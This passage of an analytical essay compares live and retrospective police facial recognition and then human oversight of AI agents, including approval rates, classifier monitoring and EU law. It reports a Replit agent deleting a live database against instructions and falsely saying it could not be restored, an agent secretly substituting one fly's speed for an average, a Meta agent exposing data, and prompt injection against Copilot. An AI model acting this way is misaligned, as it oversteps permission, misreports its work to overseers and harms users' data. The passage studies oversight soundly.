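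In the survey, 81% of respondents thought retrospective use was always or usually acceptable, compared with 59% for live use to find suspects. Only 1% thought retrospective use was never acceptable, compared with 8% for live use.

This result may not support the Act's ranking, because the two scenarios differed in more than timing. In the retrospective one, police had a picture of a suspect from a crime scene and wanted a name. In the live one, a camera on a van scanned everyone who passed. Respondents may have objected to scanning a crowd rather than to identifying people in real time. The survey would have tested the effect of timing better if it had also included a scenario in which police identified everyone in a month-old video of a march.

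A survey for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found a smaller gap between live and retrospective use. In February 2025, 77% of 3,216 people were comfortable with police using facial recognition to identify suspects after an incident, 72% with live use to find suspects at large events, and 63% with live monitoring of crowds at protests. The nine-point difference between the two live uses is larger than the five-point difference between retrospective use and live use at large events, which suggests the setting matters at least as much as the timing.

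The ICO's researchers also held focus groups, which help explain the preference for retrospective use. Participants often said it felt no different from what they assumed police already did with CCTV. Some thought it fairer because it involved no real-time decisions. Others believed, wrongly, that live systems ran constantly and scanned everyone in sight.

Neither survey shows which use deters more people. Someone can approve of a police power and still avoid a protest because of it, and the people most likely to stay away may be a small minority whose views barely change the average. Interviews can reach these people but can't show how many stay at home. In one Dutch project, researchers observed Extinction Rebellion protests in The Hague and interviewed activists, police officers and others about chilling effects (Big Data & Society, 2025).

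An experiment could test whether live identification deters people from attending a march more than retrospective identification does. Researchers could tell one group that police would scan the march live, another that police would search video of it later, and a third that there would be only ordinary CCTV, and then ask all three whether they would go. Varying how long police would keep the video would also show whether people care more about how far back police can search than about how long after the march police identify people.

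### What police gain from each use

Police value retrospective searches because they can identify a person when there is no other lead. The government's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition*, adds that they can help to identify missing people and the dead. Police chiefs see "immense potential" in the technology, including for solving historic crimes, according to the Queen Mary page. The long look-back period is what worries privacy campaigners most, but it helps detectives with old cases, so limits on storage would make those cases harder to solve.

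The police case for live use is that it can protect people who are in danger now. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports an example that a speaker gave at a Metropolitan Police deployment in Victoria. A live system identified a convicted paedophile walking along the street hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. He was not supposed to be alone with a child, and he is back in prison. A retrospective search would probably not have helped, because police had no reported crime to investigate. If police have a photograph and some idea of where to look, live use could also help them find a missing person before that person comes to harm, or stop an attacker in time.

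Such cases may be rare. The Victoria deployment and another in Tottenham on the same day led to six arrests for offences including threats to kill, breach of a court order and possession of a lock knife. Jaffer reports in *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* that British Transport Police caught no serious offenders in the first six months of their railway trial. The force said it had deliberately set a high threshold for the kinds of offender it was looking for. This is a sensible way to limit the watchlist, but the system still has to scan every passenger who walks past.

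The benefits of live use and its worst harm both depend on police getting a match quickly. A delay long enough to stop the Moscow police from detaining Zhivtsova would also have stopped the London police from reaching the girl in time. A ban on live use therefore needs exceptions based on why police are looking for someone.

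## How often each use goes wrong, and who catches it

The longest known detentions after a false facial recognition match followed retrospective searches, in which police had days or months to check the result. This counts against the AI Act's argument that live use is riskier because it leaves little chance to correct mistakes. The records are uneven, though, because British police publish their live errors but barely count their retrospective ones.

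### How many false matches to expect

A short formula gives the expected number of false matches:

*expected false matches = faces searched × pictures in the database × false match rate*

The false match rate is the chance that the software scores two different people above the threshold.

Suppose 20,000 people walk past the station camera during a live deployment and the watchlist has 2,000 entries, so the software makes 40 million comparisons. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses. At a threshold of 0.6, about one passer-by in 6,000 caused a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. Both figures equal about one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, the station camera would produce an average of about two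 false alerts every three deployments. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would produce more than three per deployment.

Now suppose a detective searches a single frame against the Police National Database. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's software puts the database at about 19 million custody images, so the search makes that many comparisons, nearly half as many as the whole live deployment. (POST's lower figure of 16.5 million would reduce the results below by about an eighth.) At a threshold of 0.80, the database's Cognitec software makes about one false match per 6.7 million comparisons, or roughly three for this frame. At 0.85, the expected number falls to about 0.2. Thresholds for different products are not comparable, so 0.80 here does not mean a stricter setting than 0.6 at the station.

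The formula doesn't depend on time. If the railway police kept the station's video overnight and ran it against the same watchlist, they should expect the same number of false matches. The detective should expect three false matches whether the search happens a minute after the theft or a year later.

Searching a larger database produces more false matches on average. A former biometrics commissioner estimated in 2023 that police unlawfully held "probably several million" custody images, Computer Weekly reported. Deleting three million of them would cut the expected false matches in every search by about a sixth.

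A blurred frame gets a lower score against the right person's photograph, so police have to lower the threshold to find him, which produces more false matches. Live images are often clearer because police position the camera to capture faces, whereas a detective has to use whatever a shop's CCTV recorded. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that custody photographs can be just as bad. A review found that a "sizeable portion" of those taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition.

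### Two error rates for live use

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after live deployments, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten of the roughly 2,000 alerts were false. For the calendar year 2025, SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests, and the Met's own *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives 12 false alerts.

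The Met prefers to divide false alerts by faces scanned, which gives 0.0003%, or about one in 300,000. Dividing them by all alerts gives 0.5%, or one in 200. The first figure is a passerby's risk of being falsely flagged, and an officer can use the second to judge how far to trust an alert. The figures differ so much because very few passersby set off an alert.

Two British trials of live facial recognition differed widely in the share of alerts that were false. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned 470,000 people with cameras mounted on street furniture and had one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the pilot led to 173 arrests. By June 2026, British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces at London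 stations and had one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

The two trials had similar error rates per face scanned. Per alert, the error rate was below 1% in Croydon and 100% on the railway, because nobody the railway police were looking for had triggered an alert. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the railway trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. A narrow watchlist of serious offenders, which is better for privacy, therefore makes each alert less trustworthy unless police also raise the threshold.

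The Met's results are much better than Mansfield's test would predict. At one false alert per 6,000 people, three million faces would have produced 500 false alerts rather than 10. The most likely explanation is that the force sets a threshold above 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that at lower settings of 0.58 and 0.56, the system also began to produce significantly more false matches for Black people than for Asian or white people.

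Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts were for Black people. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance isn't statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If 40% were, and the alerts were independent, eight or more out of 10 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. About half the people scanned would have to be Black for chance to be a plausible explanation, and Black people make up roughly 14% of London's population.

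Officers did not stop four of the 10 people, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. So people caught every one of these errors before an arrest, but they had very few to catch. Human checks worked less well when the software was worse. The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers 42 matches from six early deployments. Operators rejected 16 of them. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 whose identity they checked, 14 were the wrong person. This supports the worry about hurried checks, and it suggests that the Met's present record is due more to better software and higher thresholds than to its operators' checks.

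### The software behind retrospective searches

UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) takes these figures from an inspection by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The Met ran 31,078 searches of the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Those searches involved about 590 billion comparisons, because the database holds 19 million pictures. Checking three million faces in real time against a watchlist of 10,000 involves about 30 billion. Retrospective use therefore creates far more opportunities for the software to mistake one person for another.

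The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often the database's software does so. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 of the Met's custody images, divided evenly among Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. The table's second column gives the share of the first group of searches that found the right person. The other columns give the share of the second group that returned at least one false match.

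| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 finds two more of every hundred people police are looking for, but more than 60 times as many searches return false matches. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman was about a hundred times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman.

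The people at risk from these errors are those in the database. According to the National Physical Laboratory, most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person police are looking for. A Black woman whom police photographed years ago is therefore most at risk when they search for another Black woman.

This also means the earlier figure of three false matches per search is only a rough average. The real database does not contain equal numbers from each group, and false matches cluster around certain faces, so many searches will return none and a few will return a long list. Each group's share of the false matches also depends on whom police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates when the searches covered all groups equally, but 9% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest numbers.

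The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the threshold police use. The government's *Summary* says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between ethnic groups become large.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of getting fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The complaint was reasonable, since a stricter threshold also loses correct matches, especially from blurred frames. But police chiefs could have kept the stricter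 setting as the default and lowered it for serious crimes. The data protection regulator was not told about the bias until late November 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the new software made no errors of either kind on the same photographs, across a range of thresholds. This is a large improvement and has nothing to do with timing. False matches could still occur, though. Even with no errors in 3,914 searches, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,300, which in a database a hundred times larger would mean a false match in roughly one search in 12. Real crime-scene images are also lower in quality than the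 laboratory's.

### Checks that police had time for

The government defended the old software by saying that police check its results and look for other evidence before they act. Police usually have enough time to do both after a retrospective search.

In November 2026 the inspectorate reported that police did not always do this. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others acted without enough corroboration, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. A year and a half earlier, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and search the databases before closing any investigation,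 as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported.

Police paperwork is also weaker for retrospective use. The ICO audited five police forces and found that they complied with data protection law better in live use than in retrospective use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. CaraComp reports that forces do not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

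Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. Two months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary about 100 miles away after a retrospective search picked out his custody photograph. They held him for nearly 10 hours.

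Comparing the Met's 10 false alerts with the earlier figure of zero doesn't show that retrospective use is safer, because a false retrospective match can stay hidden. A false live alert usually comes to light within minutes, since the person is there and can say who they are. If an operator rejects a false retrospective match, there may be no record of it. If an investigator looks into the person and moves on, that person may never find out. If a court convicts them, the match is counted as a success. Until police record what happened to each suggested match, nobody can calculate how often these searches lead to the wrong person.

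### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American cases best show how such errors go uncaught. The Washington Post investigation *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) identified eight people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. All eight arrests followed retrospective searches, as did at least two wrongful arrests that came to light later, those of Trevis Williams in New York and Angela Lipps in Tennessee.

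All ten cases involved retrospective use, but American police have rarely used anything else. The main known exception is New Orleans, where a private camera network sent officers live alerts for about two years. The cases are therefore no basis for comparing the risk per search of the two uses, though they do show that a long delay is not enough to stop a false match from leading to an arrest.

The longest delay was in Robert Williams's case. Somebody stole watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018. In March 2019 an examiner ran a frame from the shop's video through face recognition software, which suggested Williams's old driving licence photograph. Police then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she chose Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020, ten months after the match, without asking where he had been on the day of the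 theft. In the interview he held the picture from the shop next to his face, and the detectives could see that it showed someone else.

The photo line-up isn't an independent check on the software's match. The software picks out the person in the database who most resembles the thief, so a witness who sees that person's photo among five less similar ones is likely to choose it too. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

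The Washington Post reporters concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the eight through basic work such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. In Nijeer Parks's case, police also had fingerprints and DNA from the scene that were not his. New York police arrested Trevis Williams although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) counts about 26,000 searches by that force and reports wider gaps in their oversight. Guariglia argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that a record like this means police cannot be trusted with the technology, however accurate it becomes. The skipped checks also support the narrower remedy of requiring independent evidence before any arrest.

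### Half an hour at London Bridge

Shaun Thompson, who works to prevent knife crime, was walking past London Bridge station in February 2024 when a live facial recognition camera wrongly flagged him as a suspect. Officers stopped him but did not arrest him. By his account, they kept him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He told the BBC the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive". Thompson and Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, challenged the Met's use of the technology in the High Court and lost.

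| Person | Search | Time held | What pointed to a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaun Thompson, London, 2024 | Live | 30 minutes, no arrest | His identity documents |
| Alvi Choudhury, Southampton, 2026 | Retrospective | Nearly 10 hours | By his account, the burglar looked much younger |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Retrospective | About 30 hours | His face, next to the picture |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Retrospective | More than two days | His height |
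| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Retrospective | 10 days | Fingerprints, DNA and a receipt from another town |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Retrospective | More than five months | Bank records that placed her in another state |

Part of the difference is due to American criminal justice. Lipps spent months in jail largely because she was waiting for extradition to North Dakota, and an arrest based on a live match could have left her in the same position. The table also includes only cases that reached the press, so it probably over-represents the worst ones.

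But there is a reason to expect live errors to be corrected sooner. An officer who stops somebody on a live alert wants to know whether this is the person on the watchlist, and a passport or bank card can usually settle that. After a retrospective match, police already know who the suspect is and need to find out whether that person committed the crime, which proof of identity can't show. Delay gives police time to check, but it also makes innocence harder to prove. An innocent suspect has to show where they were on a particular afternoon, perhaps months ago, which they may not remember, and the video that would have cleared them may no longer exist.

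Live errors can still add up, since a force that scans millions of people at a low threshold could mistakenly stop thousands of them for a few minutes each. Even a single stop could go badly wrong in far less than half an hour if armed officers are looking for a violent suspect.

### How well people check a suggested match

Experiments suggest that people are poor at correcting face recognition software even when they don't have to act before someone walks away. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) reports five experiments in which volunteers judged whether two pictures showed the same person, with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The help made them more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often accepted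 its wrong ones, even when the experimenters placed the errors on pairs that people normally find easy.

The suggestion seems to change how much resemblance people require before calling two faces a match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, after telling some of them that a computer or another person had already judged the pair. The volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but a label of "same person" made them readier to call any pair a match. The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human. The AI Act will require two checkers, and the second should therefore not see what the first decided.

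*Effects of Time Pressure and Time Passage on Face-Matching Accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) found that tight time limits made people less accurate, which is consistent with the Act's preamble. But people also became less accurate as they compared more pairs, and more likely to mistake two different people for the same person. An operator who reviews retrospective searches all day has the same problem, and waiting a week before each search would not help.

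White and colleagues' *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) is the study closest to a database search. It used lists of candidates that real software had drawn from a large collection of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used such a system at work every day did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better but still made many mistakes.

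None of these experiments gave participants the rest of a police file. An investigator who can check an alibi or a fingerprint has better ways to catch a false match than looking at the faces again, but police in the American cases did not make such checks.

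## AI agents that act and AI systems that advise

An AI agent can act on its own output, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it. The time a person has to check the output before it takes effect matters most, as it does when police act on a match. People don't always use that time well. In one large test, they approved 86% of the dangerous commands that an agent appeared to propose.

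### The agent's cycle and four chances to intervene

An agent works in a cycle. It observes something, such as the contents of a file or web page. A language model chooses the next step towards the user's goal, and the agent carries out that step with a tool, such as a program that runs code or makes payments. It then observes the result and repeats the cycle. An advisory system may go through the same cycle while it gathers information, but it finishes with a recommendation.

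Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that users hand over discretion as well as work to agents. The user states a goal, and the agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions. The agent can misread the goal or depart from a good plan.

A person can intervene at four points:

1. approving the plan before the agent starts
2. approving each action while the agent waits
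3. interrupting the agent while it works
4. reviewing the log afterwards and undoing any mistakes

An agent that needs approval waits for as long as the reviewer takes. Without that pause, a person can prevent lasting harm only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to stop or undo < time until the effect is permanent*

A company can give people more time to check an agent's work by delaying its actions or making them reversible. It can also make checking faster by making the work easier to follow. One researcher whom Passi and Singh observed checks an analysis of walking flies with a simple plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so he can see at a glance if the lines don't. But the plot can look plausible even when every label is off by one video frame.

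### One invoice, paid two ways

Suppose a fraudster sends a company an invoice for €18,400 at nine in the morning. The invoice seems to come from the company's usual packaging supplier and matches a real order, but it gives a new bank account.

If the company uses an advisory system, the software recommends payment at 9:01 and notes that the account has changed. Five hours later, a clerk reads the recommendation and discovers the fraud in a ten-minute call to the supplier, using the number in the company's records.

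If the company uses an agent, the software reaches the same conclusion at 9:01, updates the supplier's details and sends an instant transfer. In the euro area, the transfer arrives within ten seconds, so there is no time for a ten-minute phone call before the fraudster can move the money elsewhere.

| Point of intervention | What the clerk sees | Time available | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
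| Approving the plan | "Pay every invoice that matches an order" | As long as the clerk wants | Catches the fraud only if the clerk thinks to ask about new accounts |
| Approving each action | Requests to change the account and to pay | As long as the clerk wants, but with other requests waiting | Catches the fraud if the clerk phones the supplier |
| Interrupting | A moving list of actions | Ten seconds | Almost certainly too late |
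| Reviewing the log | A completed payment | Until the fraudster moves the money | Probably too late |

The company could change the interval without changing the model. If it held every payment to a new account for 24 hours, the agent would leave more time for checking than the advisory system does.

The number of approvals also matters. If the company receives 200 invoices a day and the agent asks for approval three times per invoice, the clerk would need ten hours a day at one minute per request. If the agent asks only about new accounts, and there are two of those a day, the clerk has time to phone both suppliers. The advisory system's recommendations can also go unchecked. A clerk who has had five hours to review all 200 might approve them at two o'clock with one click, without checking any.

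### How well people check plans and actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most detailed figures, which cover the company's coding agent. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A user may reject a harmless plan just because they prefer another approach, but people still seem to read plans more critically than individual requests.

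Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People also get worse at comparing faces the longer they do it.

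Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so adding human reviewers who performed like them would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

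Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it published them to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they would not have lost any of their own work if a mistake occurred. Data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

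Many users had already found ways to avoid permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. By summer 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so a law that required approval of every action would require a great many decisions from people who have shown they don't want to make them.

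An automatic check is fast enough that even an instant payment could wait for it. But catching 89% of dangerous commands still means missing more than one in ten, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval, but worried more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A fraudulent invoice could contain such instructions. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves.

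### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Experienced users rely less on approving an agent's actions and more on interrupting it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops.

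Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards active monitoring. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that people interrupt in time to prevent harm. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions are meant to improve the agent's work, and someone who is good at them might still miss a destructive command that runs in under a second.

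Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic treats these pauses as a form of oversight, but Claude stopped to get approval before acting in only 11% of them. In 35%, it asked the user to choose between approaches.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. By August, companies were leaving agents to work for much longer. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning.

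Nobody at Nuro has to be ready to interrupt those agents overnight, because they finish with a pull request, a proposed code change that takes effect only if an engineer accepts it. An agent may take thousands of actions, but it only advises on changes to the company's main code. One system can therefore act as an agent inside a closed workspace and only advise outside it.

Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classification sometimes included human involvement where there was none.

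Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would ask for approval about four times if it asked only about irreversible ones, and a person could give each request proper attention. This supports Anthropic's advice that governments should not require people to approve every action, but it does not make those four approvals unnecessary. The figure depends on Claude's judgement of each action in isolation, and several reversible actions can add up to something that nobody can undo.

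### Incidents and logs

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application and had told it repeatedly to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the records, but he recovered them.

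Lemkin had no realistic chance to interrupt the deletion. He had in effect required approval for each action, but the requirement existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could ignore it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that the agent could no longer reach live data during ordinary development. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends this kind of control, favouring limits built into the system over instructions to the agent, especially for riskier actions.

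The agent's account of whether Lemkin could undo its action was useless. He got his data back because a usable copy existed. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends partly on what the deployer has prepared.

A backup does not help when an agent reveals a secret. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Closing off access would not retrieve anything already copied. Srikumar and Nguyen also describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract a user's files by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything. People use Copilot largely for summaries and drafts, so a product that seems only to advise can cause harm directly if it can send data out.

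A log may be hard to use even when there is time to review it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. A reviewer would need about half an hour to read them at a normal speed, and the user could have looked up the answer in less time.

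Reviewing only the result is quicker but misses some errors. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used one fly's speed instead, and the answer happened to fall within the permitted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. On another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

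An agent's explanations of its own actions can be incomplete or false, so deployers cannot rely on them in place of automatic records. But a report by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, found that today's agent software does not consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

### The case for detecting failures as they happen

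Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, argues that companies should automatically monitor AI agents as they run, because an agent's actions can cause harm directly and a check on the final result may come too late. The monitoring system would look for unusual behaviour and either stop the agent or alert a person.

How much monitoring an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be (stakes), how easily somebody could correct it (reversibility), and what the agent's design lets it do (affordances), such as choosing its own tools or remembering information between sessions. An agent that summarises meetings needs little monitoring. One that pays suppliers needs much more, because the report classes financial transactions as irreversible.

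The report recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of steps. Checks across a series matter because individually harmless actions can be dangerous together. Changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are both routine, but an agent that changes the details and then immediately pays an invoice may be paying a fraudster. A person approving the two requests separately could easily miss the connection.

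A law that treated all real-time AI with suspicion would discourage the live monitoring that makes agents safer. But this monitoring also reduces privacy, because a log of an agent's work includes data about the people it deals with. Srikumar, who led the 2025 report, and Nguyen want limits on what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. Privacy groups want similar limits for stored camera footage.

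The proposal would also take a lot of data and staff time. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check thousands of new customers a day. Recording every step would produce an impractical amount of data, and someone would still have to review the alerts from automatic detection. In cybersecurity, where companies have monitored networks for decades, analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout. A bank's reviewers could end up in much the same position as the testers who approved dangerous commands.

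Srikumar and Nguyen suggest concentrating on the riskiest agents. Anthropic did something similar with the classifiers that check its models' outputs for policy violations. It now runs a light check on everything and a heavier one only on the small share that looks risky, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

Another objection is that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only for failures that somebody predicted. That is true, but many expensive failures are predictable. A fixed rule that holds payments to new accounts would stop the false invoice without any monitoring, and separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records. It makes sense to apply such limits first and use live monitoring for the failures they don't prevent.

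### When advice counts as a decision

If a person nearly always accepts a system's advice, the system effectively makes the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this idea to credit scores in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21).

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked the agency what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, calling this a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

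The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

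SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but argued that it decided nothing. Accepting this argument would have left a gap, because a bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision, and it could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

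The judgment did not depend on the time between the score and the refusal. A bank that waits a week and then follows the score without checking it is in the same position as one that follows it immediately.

One weakness of the test is that the Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. A bank might follow a score in 97% of cases because its staff are careless or because the score is very accurate. The judgment may cover both cases, since it depends on how much the recipient relies on the score, not how carefully. That is reasonable for a law that gives people a right to an explanation, because someone refused a loan needs to know why even if the score was right. It would be less reasonable as a test of whether a system is dangerous.

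A bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign every refusal. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into legislation, based on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

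Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not help a packaging firm whose invoice the software wrongly rejected. It would matter if the same software screened job applicants. An agent that rejected applicants by itself would clearly be making automated decisions. After *SCHUFA*, a system that ranked applicants for a manager who always followed the ranking would probably be making them too, although that judgment concerned credit scores.

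In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. Under the proposal, a company could use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the proposal was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, and disagreement about its content had delayed a vote planned for late June.

### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

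Article 22 gives rights to the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act governs how developers design the system. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Software that pays suppliers is not normally classed as high-risk. Article 14 and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

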